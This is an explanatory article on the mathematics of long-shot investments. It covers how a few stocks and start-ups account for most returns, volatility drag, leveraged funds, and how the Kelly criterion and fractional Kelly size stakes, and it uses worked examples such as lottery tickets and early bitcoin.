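The paper calls unlimited returns unrealistic and puts the largest returns of the past two decades at between 50 and 1,000 times the stake. Capping returns at 1,000 times the stake lowers the average return per dollar from $7.35 to $2.65, and capping them at 50 times lowers it to $1.89. An investor's estimate of the edge therefore depends heavily on events too rare to measure well. The formula also assumes that every investment returns at least 35 cents on the dollar, but most losing ones return nothing.

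The most direct evidence on holding many start-ups comes from AngelList, an online platform for investing in them. *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns* (Koh and Othman, 2020) examined 10,665 of its customers' portfolios. Fewer than half of the investors with three or fewer companies were in profit, compared with almost 90 percent of those with 90 or more. The median investor with at most five companies had made nothing, while the median investor with more than five had made 9.1 percent a year.

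Much of that profit was unrealized because the investors had not yet sold many of their holdings. The portfolios also overlapped in time, so the figure of 90 percent may reflect a good period for start-ups as much as the benefits of diversification. AngelList had a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sold funds that invested in many start-ups.

Larger portfolios also had higher average returns, by about 0.07 percentage points a year for each extra company. Diversification usually narrows the range of results without changing the average. Koh and Othman suggest that returns may be so dominated by extreme winners that the average keeps rising as portfolios grow. They concede that better investors may simply make more investments. Both explanations fit the data, so a newcomer who invests in 90 start-ups shouldn't expect to match the returns of investors who had already done so.

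### One fact, two conclusions

Listed companies show a milder version of the same pattern. As mentioned earlier, about 4 percent of US companies account for the stock market's entire net gain beyond what the same money would have earned in Treasury bills. That figure comes from Bessembinder's *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), which covers about 25,300 companies from 1926 to 2016.

His update, *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (2026), extends the data to the end of 2025. Of 29,081 companies, 1,082 (3.72 percent) account for the whole net gain of $91 trillion, and 46 account for half of it, down from 89 in the data to 2016. The median stock lost 6.9 percent over its time on the market, while the mean return was over 30,000 percent.

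About 10,800 of the other 96 percent of companies beat Treasury bills, and their gains offset the losses of the 17,200 that didn't. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Hank Bessembinder's 100-Year Study Shows Most Stocks Don't Even Beat Cash* (2026), 41 percent of stocks beat Treasury bills over their lifetimes, and 28 percent kept up with the market as a whole.

Stock pickers see these figures as a reason to hunt for the next great winner, since its gains could cover the losses from many failures. Advocates of index funds, which hold the whole market, conclude that investors should own everything, because anyone who picks a few stocks will probably miss the winners. Morningstar's *Only 2.4% of companies deliver all net shareholder wealth* quotes Bessembinder comparing his study to a Rorschach test, in which people see different things in the same inkblot. Baillie Gifford, a Scottish fund manager,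 paid for his later study of global stocks.

In a hypothetical market of 100 stocks, 96 end at their starting price and four rise to 51 times theirs. Someone who invests equal amounts in all 100 is certain to triple their money. Someone who invests equal amounts in ten chosen at random also triples their money on average, but has a 65 percent chance of picking no winners and making no profit. Without skill, choosing fewer stocks adds risk and leaves the expected return unchanged.

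A skilled investor whose picks are twice as likely to be winners makes five times the original stake on average. The enormous gains of a few stocks increase the reward for skill, but they are not evidence that a particular investor has it. The case for hunting long shots depends on having that skill, unlike the case for owning the whole market.

Bessembinder found the same thing in simulations using real prices. He picked a new random set of stocks each month and followed the results over ten-year periods. Holding one stock at a time beat Treasury bills in 48 percent of trials, holding five in 72 percent, and holding 100 in 93 percent. Even with 25 stocks, the investor beat the overall market only 45 percent of the time, before trading costs.

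He concludes that most people should hold cheap, diversified funds and a minority with a real advantage should pick stocks. He also allows that long-term investors who especially value the chance of a very large gain might reasonably hold fewer stocks, knowing they will probably trail the market.

His data give little support to buying stocks that look like lottery tickets. The 30 stocks with the highest lifetime returns had a median return of only 13 percent a year, and most traded for close to a century. The best, the tobacco company Altria, returned 16.5 percent a year and turned $1 into $4.4 million. Recent winners have grown faster, and the chipmaker Nvidia alone produced 9 percent of the net wealth created since 2016. But stocks with extreme recent jumps have done worse than average as a group, so someone who picks among them at random can't expect to match the market's return.

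### A fixed share for speculation

A common compromise is to keep most savings in diversified funds and set aside a small fixed share, say 5 percent, for speculation. This limits losses well if the investor never adds to the speculative money. If all of it disappears, the investor ends up with 5 percent less than if everything had gone into the diversified funds. As with the barbell strategy, an investor who refills the speculative share every year and keeps losing it has no such protection.

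A fixed share is a much weaker guide to how much to invest, because it ignores both edge and variance. The best share for a bet with no edge is zero. For the 2 percent ticket, with *A* again set at 4, the best holding is 0.13 percent of savings if the whole stake goes on one draw, and 5 percent is about 39 times that amount. Splitting the stake evenly across 100 independent draws cuts its variance to a hundredth and raises the best holding to 13 percent, so 5 percent would then be too little.

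Keeping a small share of savings in bad bets can cost little each year, but the losses compound. Suppose an investor always keeps 5 percent of savings in lottery-like stocks that trail the rest of the market by 12 percentage points a year, roughly the gap found for the most extreme US stocks. That lowers the overall return by 0.6 points a year. If the other investments earn 7 percent a year, the investor has about 16 percent less after 30 years than if all the savings had earned 7 percent.

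The rule also offers little guidance on what to do when the bets succeed. If the speculative 5 percent grows twentyfold while the rest of the investor's wealth stays the same, it makes up just over half of the total. To return to the fixed share, the investor would have to sell nearly all of the speculative holdings.

The advice makes more sense as a way to contain a habit or to test one's skill with little money. An investor testing skill should record every purchase and compare the total return with an index fund's. Telling skill from luck takes a great many long shots, so it makes sense to begin with far less than 5 percent.

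## Average wealth and typical wealth

A favourable bet raises average wealth every time people take it. It can still make most of them poorer if they keep staking a large share of their money, because gains and losses compound. Someone who loses 40 percent needs a gain of 67 percent to recover, since the gain starts from a smaller sum.

### A coin that makes most players poorer

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, use a coin toss to show the problem. Heads adds 50 percent to the player's wealth and tails takes away 40 percent. On average, one toss multiplies wealth by

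½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

which is a gain of 5 percent.

After two tosses, a player who started with $100 has $225, $90, $90 or $36, with equal probability. The average is $110.25, but three of the four outcomes are losses. A head and a tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A player who gets equal numbers of heads and tails therefore loses 10 percent every two rounds, or about 5 percent a round.

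| Rounds | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110 | $90 | 25% |
| 20 | $265 | $35 | 25% |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |

A few lucky players account for the high mean. After 20 rounds, the 6 percent of players who threw at least 14 heads own about two-thirds of all the money.

A single toss has no skewness, but 20 rounds of reinvesting produce a distribution with a skewness of about 43, compared with 6.9 for the 2 percent lottery ticket. *Long-Horizon Stock Returns Are Positively Skewed* (Farago and Hjalmarsson, 2021) shows that, in general, compounding returns for long enough produces a long right tail, even if each month's returns are symmetrical. The more volatile the asset, the longer the tail. This helps explain why the median stock in Bessembinder's data lost money while the mean return was very large.

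The player is likely to lose money only because they stake everything each round. If they instead bet $100 each round, regardless of earlier results, and had enough other money to cover the losses, they would win $50 or lose $40 each time. Their chance of being ahead after 100 rounds would then be 86 percent instead of 14.

Sharing the results also helps. If three players toss separately and divide their money equally after every round, their typical wealth grows by about 1.6 percent a round. The mean is a better guide for a large group that pools its money than for one person playing alone.

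### The growth rate

Wealth after many rounds is the starting sum multiplied by one factor per round. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the change in log wealth is a sum of separate random amounts. By the law of large numbers, the average of those amounts settles down to its expected value as the rounds accumulate. That expected value is the growth rate:

*g* = expected value of ln(wealth after the bet ÷ wealth before it).

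For the coin,

*g* = ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.053,

which corresponds to a loss of 5.1 percent a round. Peters and Gell-Mann go further and propose the growth rate as a standard for judging gambles, which is a separate and disputed claim.

There is a useful shortcut. For a small return *r*, ln(1 + *r*) is close to *r* − *r*²/2. Averaging this gives

growth rate ≈ mean return − ½ × variance.

The second term is often called volatility drag. The coin has a mean return of 0.05 and a variance of 0.2025, so the shortcut gives −0.051, very close to the exact figure. *Diversification Return, Portfolio Rebalancing, and the Commodity Return Puzzle* (Willenbrock, 2011) gives a simpler example. An asset that gains 50 percent and then loses 50 percent has an average return of zero, but its owner has lost a quarter of the money.

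Volatility drag matters for ordinary investments too. Money earning a steady 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years. But if 7 percent is the mean return and volatility is 17 percent, the chance of having doubled the money reaches one-half only after 13 years, according to Farago and Hjalmarsson. With a volatility of 30 percent, it takes more than 22 years.

### Where the shortcut fails

The shortcut works badly for long shots. Suppose someone stakes 2 percent of their wealth on the 2 percent ticket, which pays 100 times its price if it wins. The mean return on total wealth is 2 percent and the variance is 0.0784, so the shortcut gives a growth rate of −1.9 percent per draw. The exact calculation is

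0.02 × ln 2.98 + 0.98 × ln 0.98 ≈ 0.002,

or growth of 0.2 percent. The shortcut has the wrong sign.

The error comes from the size of the win. The expression *r* − *r*²/2 peaks at a gain of 100 percent and then falls, so a gain of 198 percent scores about the same as a gain of 2 percent. Hassett, Sears and Trennepohl (1982), in *Asset Preference and the Measurement of Expected Utility*, warned about this when options trading was making highly skewed returns more common.

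Adding a term for skewness doesn't solve the problem. For the 2 percent stake, it changes the estimate from −1.9 percent to about +3 percent, which is far too high. Hassett and colleagues imagine five assets, one of which returns 5.2 times its price each year while the other four return 0.2 times theirs. Owning all five guarantees a gain of 20 percent. Putting everything into one asset, chosen at random each year, cuts typical wealth by more than 60 percent a year. The formula with a skewness term still ranks the single asset above owning all five.

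The shortcut works very well for diversified portfolios. Markowitz (2012), in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, reports tests of a similar approximation against the exact average of log wealth. The correlation was 0.997 for the annual returns of 149 investment funds and 0.880 for those of single stocks, but it rose to 0.998 for portfolios of just five or six stocks. For a lottery-like asset, it is better to calculate the logarithms directly.

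### What a 1 percent position can do

Suppose someone puts 1 percent of their wealth into a long shot and the other 99 percent stays unchanged. If the long shot rises tenfold, total wealth becomes

0.99 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09

times what it was, a gain of 9 percent. If it rises a hundredfold, wealth becomes 1.99 times what it was.

Ordinary investing can produce the same gains more slowly. US stocks returned 10.1 percent a year from 1926 to 2025, while inflation averaged roughly 3 percent (Morrow, 2026, *The last century was great for US stocks*). That leaves about 7 percent a year after inflation, with volatility drag already included because the 10.1 percent is a compound return. At 7 percent, wealth grows by 9 percent in about 15 months and nearly doubles in ten years.

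If stocks keep growing at their historical rate, which nobody can guarantee, an investor has roughly an even chance of doubling their money in about ten years. A fairly priced long shot has at most a 1 in 100 chance of rising a hundredfold. Someone who puts 1 percent of their wealth each year into a new long shot with a 1 percent chance of paying a hundredfold has a 26 percent chance of winning at least once in 30 years. Without a win, they end up with 26 percent less than if they had kept the money in their other investments.

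Even if the chance of winning doubles to 2 percent, staking 1 percent of wealth adds only about 0.4 percent per draw to the growth rate. The growth rate describes typical results well only after many draws. After 34 draws, the median player still hasn't won and has lost 29 percent of their starting wealth, but after 35, the median player has won once and is 41 percent ahead.

For people who are still saving, new contributions can matter more than either kind of return. Someone who starts with $10,000, adds $5,000 at the end of each year and earns 7 percent a year has about $89,000 after ten years, of which less than $20,000 comes from the original $10,000. If a $100 position grew a hundredfold, it would add $9,900, about two years' contributions. For a retired person with $500,000 and no new savings, a 1 percent position that grew a hundredfold would add $495,000, but no future contributions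 would make up for a loss.

Regular saving also makes small losses easier to absorb. A saver who spends $100 of each year's income on a long shot is more like the player who bets a fixed sum on each coin flip than the one who bets everything. Losing one year doesn't shrink the next year's bet, so the losses add up without compounding, though each $100 could have earned a return elsewhere.

### Stakes large enough to matter

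A larger stake makes a win matter more. The table shows what happens when someone repeatedly stakes a fixed share of their wealth on the 2 percent ticket, with one ticket number per draw.

| Share staked | Gain in wealth from a win | Mean gain per draw | Typical growth per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 0.39% |
| 2% | 198% | 2% | 0.20% |
| 5% | 495% | 5% | −1.4% |
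| 10% | 990% | 10% | −5.4% |

The mean gain per draw rises in proportion to the stake, but typical wealth grows fastest when the stake is about 1 percent of current wealth, the amount the Kelly criterion recommends. Above about 2.5 percent, typical wealth shrinks. After 100 draws at 5 percent, mean wealth is 131 times the starting sum, while median wealth is less than a quarter of it.

Few tickets are this good. A fair one reduces the growth rate at any stake, and an overpriced one reduces it further. Stakes large enough for a life-changing win are therefore often ruinous when the bet is repeated. A person who stakes 5 percent of their wealth once can lose no more than that, but has a 98 percent chance of losing it.

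Regular saving in diversified funds builds wealth mostly through contributions and moderate returns that arrive in many different years. A bet with an asymmetric payoff can easily look similar, since it also involves a small loss now and the hope of a large sum later, but nearly all of its result depends on one rare event. A position small enough to be safe has to rise enormously to make much difference.

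### Trimming a winner

Enormous rises do happen, and their effect on wealth depends heavily on how the owner trades along the way. Suppose someone with $100,000 puts $1,000 into a coin priced at $1 and keeps the rest in cash that earns nothing. The coin rises to $10, then $100, then $1,000, then falls back to $10. The table compares three strategies: never selling, rebalancing to 1 percent of wealth after every price change, and selling down to 20 percent of wealth whenever the position exceeds that share.

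| Coin's price | Never sells | Returns to 1 percent | Sells down to 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $10 | $109,000 | $109,000 | $109,000 |
| $100 | $199,000 | $119,000 | $199,000 |
| $1,000 | $1,099,000 | $130,000 | $557,000 |
| $10 | $109,000 | $128,000 | $447,000 |

Returning the position to 1 percent of wealth keeps the risk low throughout, but a thousandfold rise then adds only 30 percent to wealth. More frequent trimming reduces the gain further. *Understanding the Tracking Errors of Commodity Leveraged ETFs* (2016) gives a formula for any position continually reset to a fixed share of wealth. With a 1 percent share, a thousandfold rise multiplies wealth by 1,000^0.01, or about 1.07, plus a small bonus from rebalancing as the price swings. If the coin's volatility was 100 percent a year for ten years, the total gain would be about 13 percent.

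An investor who never sells gains from the whole rise, but the coin grows from 1 percent of their wealth to 9, then 50, then 91 percent. At the peak, a 10 percent fall in the coin's price costs $100,000, as much as the investor had at the start. Willenbrock makes the same point about buy-and-hold portfolios in general, which earn more but become riskier as the best assets take up a larger share.

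The 20 percent limit does best in this example, but only because the price crashed after two rounds of selling. If the coin had stayed at $1,000, never selling would have left the investor with almost twice as much. If it had fallen from $100 to zero, the investor who sold down to 20 percent would have kept $159,000, while the one who never sold would have had only the original $99,000 in cash. A limit can't guarantee the best result, but it lets a small bet become important without taking over the portfolio.

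Rebalancing to a fixed share also means buying more when the price falls, so losses can add up as they do with a refilled barbell. If the coin's price halves ten times and the owner restores the position to 1 percent of wealth after each fall, total wealth drops by 4.9 percent. Anyone who bought the coin because the loss was limited should therefore trim the position after gains but not add to it after losses.

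Topping up makes more sense for assets that are likely to recover. In Willenbrock's example, one asset gains 25 percent and then loses 20 percent, while another does the reverse. Both end where they started, but a portfolio restored to equal shares after the first period gains 5.06 percent. In a simulation Willenbrock cites, a rebalanced portfolio of 40 unrelated assets, each with zero compound growth and 30 percent volatility, grew by 4.3 percent a year. An asset that volatile must have a mean return of about 4.5 percent a year to avoid losing value over time. Rebalancing reduces the drag from volatility, so the portfolio keeps most of that mean return. Long shots that lose money on average have no positive mean return to keep, so rebalancing doesn't help with them in this way.

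### Leveraged funds

Compounding also affects funds designed to deliver two or three times an index's return each day. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's bulletin *Leveraged and Inverse ETFs* gives a two-day example. An index falls from $1,000 to $900, then rises 10 percent to $990. A fund that doubles each day's return falls 20 percent to $800, then rises 20 percent to $960. The fund has lost 4 percent, compared with 1 percent for the index. In a real case from the bulletin, an index rose about 8 percent over four months while a fund that tripled its daily returns fell 53 percent.

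*The Costs and Benefits of Leveraged ETFs* (Murray and Sammon, 2026) calculates how much an asset must rise in a year for a fund that doubles its daily returns to match owning the asset. The required rise is 8.4 percent if the asset's daily volatility is 1 percent, and 98.4 percent if it is 5 percent. Volatility drag alone would require rises of about 3 and 88 percent, so the figures seem to include fees and borrowing costs.

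Leveraged funds can outperform the assets they track despite volatility drag. Murray and Sammon found that investors in leveraged funds tracking broad stock indices gained over $40 billion more than they would have by investing the same amounts in the underlying assets at the same times. Markets had mostly risen, and index volatility was fairly low. Steady trends also help, because two daily gains of 10 percent compound to 21 percent for an asset and 44 percent for a fund that doubles its daily moves. In 2024, Nvidia shares returned 171 percent, and a fund that doubled their daily moves returned 382 percent.

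Funds tied to a single stock are more like lottery tickets. Fund companies tend to launch them on volatile stocks that have recently risen sharply, and the funds on the most volatile stocks attract the most money. In 2025, the stocks these funds track had 2.7 times the daily volatility of the indices that leveraged index funds track, which makes the drag 7.6 times as large.

Such funds can have an enormous mean return that is almost useless as a guide for investors. In a companion note, *Measuring Longer-Horizon Leveraged ETF Performance* (2026), Murray and Sammon model a $10,000 investment in a fund that triples the daily returns of a volatile asset for 20 years. The investment's expected final value is $683.6 trillion, more than their estimate of all the wealth in the world, which is roughly $600 trillion. Capping the payout at $600 trillion cuts the expected value to about $65 million.

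## How much the Kelly criterion would stake on a long shot

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the stake that makes a bettor's typical wealth grow fastest. Stanford University's *The Kelly Criterion* retells his argument, in which a gambler receives tips over an unreliable communication line. If the tips are always right, the gambler should stake everything on each one. If they are sometimes wrong but still give an edge, staking everything gives the highest expected wealth, yet the gambler loses all the money on the first wrong tip.

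Kelly's answer was to maximise the growth rate, the expected change in the logarithm of wealth. Bernoulli's logarithmic investor would do the same, but Bernoulli chose the logarithm because he thought it described what money is worth to a person. Kelly wrote that his reason had nothing to do with how the gambler values money: "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets". His argument therefore applies only when the gambler makes a long series of bets and can reinvest the winnings. Kelly mentions a man whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. The rule isn't meant for him, because his money can't compound.

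Ziemba and MacLean's *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* describes a 1961 proof about the rule by the mathematician Leo Breiman. If two people face the same series of independent bets, and one follows Kelly while the other keeps using an essentially different strategy, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the other's grows without limit as the bets continue. The proof doesn't establish how long it takes to reach a given ratio, which matters a great deal for long shots.

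### Deriving the stake

Suppose a bettor stakes a fraction *f* of their wealth on a bet that wins with probability *p* at net odds *b*. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + *fb* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, so the growth rate is

*p* ln(1 + *fb*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

Raising the stake increases the first term and reduces the second. Growth peaks where the two effects are equal:

*pb*/(1 + *fb*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*).

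Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

*fb* = *p*(*b* + 1) − 1.

The right-hand side is the edge, so the Kelly stake is

*f* = edge/*b*.

If the edge is zero or negative, any stake lowers growth, so the best stake is zero, however large the payoff.

When two bets have the same edge, the Kelly criterion stakes less on the one with longer odds. A Stanford University page compares a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, at even money, with a loaded die that shows a six 20 percent of the time and pays 5 to 1. Both bets have an edge of 20 percent, but Kelly would stake 20 percent of wealth on the coin and 4 percent on the die. At net odds of 99 to 1, the same edge would justify a stake of 0.2 percent.

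A win always raises a Kelly bettor's wealth by exactly the edge, because the proportional gain from winning is *fb* and *fb* = edge. The 2 percent ticket has an edge of 100 percent and net odds of 99, so its Kelly stake is 1/99 of wealth, or 1.01 percent, and a win doubles the bettor's money. If a ticket's edge is 30 percent, a win adds 30 percent to wealth, whether the ticket pays a hundred times its price or a million times. A Kelly bettor can therefore expect a life-changing win from a single bet only if the edge is enormous.

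The typical gain is modest too, since the ticket's growth rate peaks at about 0.39 percent a draw and turns negative above a stake of about 2.5 percent. Ziemba and MacLean's rule of thumb is that growth falls to zero at twice the Kelly stake. This works well for blackjack, where a skilled player's edge is about 2 percent. For the 2 percent ticket, the limit is two and a half times the Kelly stake because the edge is so large. Staking between the Kelly amount and that limit brings more risk and less growth, so a bettor who cares only about growth and safety has no reason to do it.

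Ziemba (2016) lists extremely large bets among the criterion's bad properties, but these arise when a win is likely. Ziemba and MacLean give the example of the investor Mohnish Pabrai, who bought shares in Stewart Enterprises. The investment had an 80 percent chance of at least doubling within two years, a 19 percent chance of breaking even and a 1 percent chance of losing everything. If the shares could do no better than double, the expected return is 79 percent, which is less than the ticket's. The Kelly stake is still 97.5 percent of wealth, whereas Pabrai invested 10 percent.

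*Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (Tepelyan and Lam, 2026) shows that when the edge is small, the Kelly stake is close to the edge divided by the variance. This is the earlier mean-variance rule with the dislike of risk, *A*, set to 1. For the 2 percent ticket, the approximation gives 0.51 percent, about half the true Kelly stake, because it penalizes variance even when it comes from a large win.

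### Tiny chances of a huge payoff

In early 2011, a bitcoin cost 91 cents. If success would have made it worth $5,000, the net odds were about 5,500. The stake then depended almost entirely on the chance of success:

| Chance of success | Edge | Kelly stake | Stake for someone with $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018% (break-even) | 0% | 0 | $0 |
| 0.05% | 175% | 0.03% | $3 |
| 0.1% | 449% | 0.08% | $8 |
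| 0.5% | 2,647% | 0.48% | $48 |

Gwern estimated the chance at 0.05 percent, but an arithmetic slip turned it into half a percent. The slip raised the chance tenfold and the Kelly stake fifteenfold, to 0.48 percent of wealth. Someone who repeatedly staked that much on bets with a true chance of 0.05 percent would typically lose about 0.3 percent of their wealth per bet, even though each bet had an expected profit of 175 percent of the stake.

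Tepelyan and Lam also point out that the Kelly stake, as a fraction of the bettor's wealth, is always smaller than the probability of winning. If the chance is one in a million, a Kelly bettor with $100,000 would stake less than 10 cents, however large the prize. This gives Kelly bettors some protection against arguments like Pascal's mugging, in which the other party can keep promising a bigger prize.

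The protection matters less for a single small purchase. Moldbug advised buying up to ten coins, for about $9. If each coin had a one-in-a-million chance of being worth $4.8 million, the Kelly stake for someone with $100,000 was 8 cents, so $9 would have been far too much. But losing $9 would have cost that person less than 0.01 percent of their wealth, and the overspending would add up only if they made many similar purchases.

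The Kelly stake also depends on what counts as wealth. Bernoulli included a person's capacity to earn, according to Stanford University's page. If Bitcoin had a 0.05 percent chance of paying off, a graduate with $10,000 in the bank and future earnings worth $1 million today would then stake about $320 instead of $3. However, future earnings are harder to stake than cash, and ten failed $320 bets would use up about a third of the graduate's savings before the earnings arrived. A stake closer to $3 suits someone who needs the cash soon.

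### A lottery ticket for the very rich

The favourable Lotto Texas drawing had an expected return of about 30 percent and a jackpot worth $33.8 million after tax. If the jackpot were the only prize, the Kelly stake would be roughly

0.30/33,800,000,

or one part in 113 million. A single $1 ticket would be the right stake for someone with about $113 million. This is an approximation, because the drawing also had smaller prizes and a winner might have had to share the jackpot. Allowing for the smaller prizes brings the figure down to a little over $100 million.

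Buying one ticket becomes better than buying none at the earlier threshold of more than $40 million in wealth. At that level, $1 is still more than twice the ideal stake, but the lottery doesn't sell smaller tickets. KDnuggets' *How to Tackle a Lottery with Mathematics* (2016) does the same calculation for a hypothetical $2 ticket worth $2.50 on average, with a $10 million prize. By the Kelly formula, that ticket is the ideal stake for someone with $40 million.

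Even the very rich would have to wait a long time for their money to grow. Abrams and Garibaldi mention an analysis in which Kelly betting on lotteries would probably take millions of years to produce a positive return. They cite MacLean, Ziemba and Blazenko's *Growth Versus Security in Dynamic Investment Analysis* (1992), which measures how much growth a bettor gives up for more safety in games such as blackjack, horse racing and lotto.

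Moffitt and Ziemba (2017), in *A Method for Winning at Lotteries*, explain the lottery case, which concerns Canada's Lotto 6/49. Players choose six numbers from 49, and many pick birthdays, so most numbers above 38 are unpopular. These numbers are no more likely to come up, but a winner who chose them will probably share the prize with fewer people. Earlier research had found that tickets made up of unpopular numbers could have a positive expected return. MacLean and his co-authors found that someone who repeatedly staked a small, growth-maximising fraction of their wealth on such tickets, while also guarding against ruin, would need millions of years to have a high probability of a favourable result.

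There are 13,983,816 ways to choose six numbers from 49, so someone who buys one ticket for each of two weekly drawings will win the jackpot about once every 134,000 years on average, and one win isn't enough to make a profit reliable. Buying more tickets would shorten the wait, but a bettor would need a vast fortune to do so without exceeding the Kelly stake.

The growth rate is also of no practical use if the edge disappears within decades, because a bettor would need a million years to realize it. Moffitt and Ziemba report that the unpopular numbers later became somewhat less unpopular, apparently because players learned.

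Much better long shots have a milder form of this problem. With the 2 percent ticket, a Kelly bettor has a 60 percent chance of being ahead after 100 draws and about a 90 percent chance after 1,000. Someone who found one such ticket a month would need 83 years to make 1,000 bets.

### When the estimate is too high

Suppose a buyer thinks a ticket has a 2 percent chance of winning, but the true chance is 1 percent. The ticket is then a fair bet, and the right stake is zero. Staking 1.01 percent gives a growth rate of

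0.01 × ln 2 + 0.99 × ln(98/99) ≈ −0.003,

a loss of about 0.3 percent a draw. After 100 draws at that rate, wealth is down by 27 percent. The buyer has followed the formula correctly throughout.

Long shots are especially sensitive to errors in the estimated chance of winning. An error of one percentage point changes the edge by *b* + 1 points, which is two points for an even-money coin and 100 for the 99-to-1 ticket.

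An overestimate of a long shot's chance is also harder to correct by watching results. Suppose a ticket wins twice in 100 draws, as expected if its chance is 2 percent. A ticket with a 1 percent chance would do at least that well 26 percent of the time. By contrast, a fair coin would land heads at least 60 times in 100 tosses only 3 percent of the time. The buyer of an obscure cryptocurrency usually has no series of identical draws to watch.

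Ziemba and MacLean cite research finding that, for ordinary investments, errors in expected returns harm a portfolio about 20 times as much as errors in covariances, which measure how assets move together. For a Kelly investor, who accepts more risk than most people, the ratio is about 100 to 1. They conclude that such an investor must estimate expected returns well to survive.

A misjudged payoff can do similar harm. Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, simulate a stock whose price is either multiplied or divided by 1.5 each round, with equal probability, alongside a bond that pays 5 percent a round. The best share to hold in the stock is 20 percent, but an investor who wrongly believes that the price will triple or fall to a third will hold 46 percent. By the growth formula, the correct stake earns about 5.3 percent a round,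 while the mistaken one earns about 4.8 percent, less than the bond alone.

A long shot can still be worth buying on expected value when its odds or payoff have been overestimated, if the margin is wide enough. If a bet looks ten times better than break-even but is really only twice as good as break-even, buying a little is still right. The Kelly stake has no comparable margin for error, because it rises with the overestimate.

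### Staking a fraction of Kelly

The usual response is fractional Kelly, staking a fixed share of the amount the formula recommends. The table shows how typical growth per draw varies with the ticket's true chance of winning, for a bettor who believes that chance is 2 percent.

| Stake | True chance 2% | True chance 1.5% | True chance 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter Kelly (0.25%) | +0.20% | +0.09% | −0.03% |
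| Half Kelly (0.51%) | +0.32% | +0.11% | −0.10% |
| Full Kelly (1.01%) | +0.39% | +0.04% | −0.31% |
| Twice Kelly (2.02%) | +0.20% | −0.36% | −0.92% |

Staking half the Kelly amount gives a good deal of protection against overestimating the chance of winning. It keeps 80 percent of the best possible growth if the estimate is right, and it is exactly the right stake if the true chance is 1.5 percent. If the ticket is only fair, half Kelly still loses money, but at a third of the rate of full Kelly.

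Uncertainty about the chance of winning doesn't by itself call for a smaller stake, however. Suppose a buyer thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1 percent or 3 percent. The expected growth rate from any stake depends only on the average of those chances, so the buyer should stake as much as if the chance were known to be 2 percent. The argument for staking less is the optimizer's curse, which means that the bets that look best are disproportionately ones the buyer has overestimated.

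Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, a paper from August 2026, turns this into a formula for trading strategies. In Li's model, the true edges of the available strategies vary around zero, and a trader estimates each edge with some error. If the true edges have variance *s*² and the errors have variance *τ*², growth is highest when the trader stakes

*s*²/(*s*² + *τ*²)

of the Kelly amount.

When the errors vary as much as the true edges, this fraction is one-half. An estimated edge is on average twice as large as the true one, so full Kelly on the estimate is twice the right stake, and the expected growth rate is zero. When the errors vary more than the true edges, full Kelly loses money over time. A trader can therefore have real information about which strategies are better and still make nothing by staking the full Kelly amount on raw estimates.

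Li notes that staking half Kelly in this case is equivalent to halving every estimated edge and then staking full Kelly. Someone who has already moved their estimates towards the average therefore doesn't need to halve the stake for the same reason.

The model is of limited use for long shots because it relies on an approximation that works for small edges and assumes that the average edge is zero. Buyers of cheap prediction-market contracts have usually lost money on average, so they should shrink their estimates towards a negative number. Suppose similar bets lose 20 percent on average and a buyer's estimates deserve half the weight. An estimated edge of 100 percent then becomes 40 percent, which justifies 40 percent of the original Kelly stake. An estimated edge of 15 percent becomes −2.5 percent, which justifies no stake at all. A buyer using half Kelly would still make that second bet,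 at half the original stake. Shrinking the estimate first is therefore safer than shrinking only the stake, because it can show the buyer that a bet isn't favourable.

Wanting more safety than Kelly offers can also justify a smaller stake. The investment firm Elm Wealth (2025) puts the risk aversion of typical investors at 2 to 3, on a scale where Bernoulli's logarithmic investor is at 1. An investor in that range who knew that the ticket had a 2 percent chance of winning would stake 0.26 to 0.42 percent of their wealth on it, roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the Kelly amount.

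### Deep losses without ruin

The Kelly formula calls for staking everything only if a win is certain. Otherwise, each stake shrinks along with the bettor's wealth, so in theory no run of losses can bring that wealth to zero. In practice, the stake can become smaller than any available bet, as when someone with $50 would need to buy half a lottery ticket.

A Kelly bettor avoids ruin but can still suffer very large losses. With the 2 percent ticket, 69 losses in a row halve the bettor's wealth, and one bettor in four will start with such a run.

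The chance of ever falling to half the starting sum is about one in two. The reason is that at the Kelly stake, the average value of 1 ÷ wealth stays the same from one draw to the next. For someone who starts with a wealth of 1, the average after one draw is

0.02 × 1/2 + 0.98 × 99/98 = 1.

Suppose the bettor stops if wealth ever halves and otherwise plays forever. 1 ÷ wealth ends at about 2 if wealth halves, and approaches zero if it never does, because wealth then grows without limit. Those two results average 1 only if each has a probability of about one-half.

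By the same reasoning, the chance of ever falling to a tenth of the starting sum is about one in ten. The bettor faces the same chances again from every new high, so someone who plays for long enough is almost certain to fall to half of some earlier peak, even though every bet is favourable and correctly sized.

For the 2 percent ticket, staking half the Kelly amount cuts the chance of ever falling to half the starting sum from about 50 percent to about 16 percent. Hsieh and Barmish (2017), in *On Kelly Betting*, treat such falls as a weakness of the standard theory, which accounts only for growth.

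Staking too much makes losses more common but raises the average result, so an investor who looked only at the average would stake too much. Ziemba and MacLean report 3,000 simulations of an investor who starts with $1,000 and divides it between US stocks and Treasury bills for 40 years. Under the Kelly strategy, the investor borrows money to hold stocks worth 153 percent of their wealth. At about half that exposure, four of the 3,000 simulations ended with less than $1,000, and mean final wealth was about $31,000. At 1.57 times the Kelly exposure, 1,125 simulations, more than a third, ended with less than $1,000, while mean final wealth was about $896,000.

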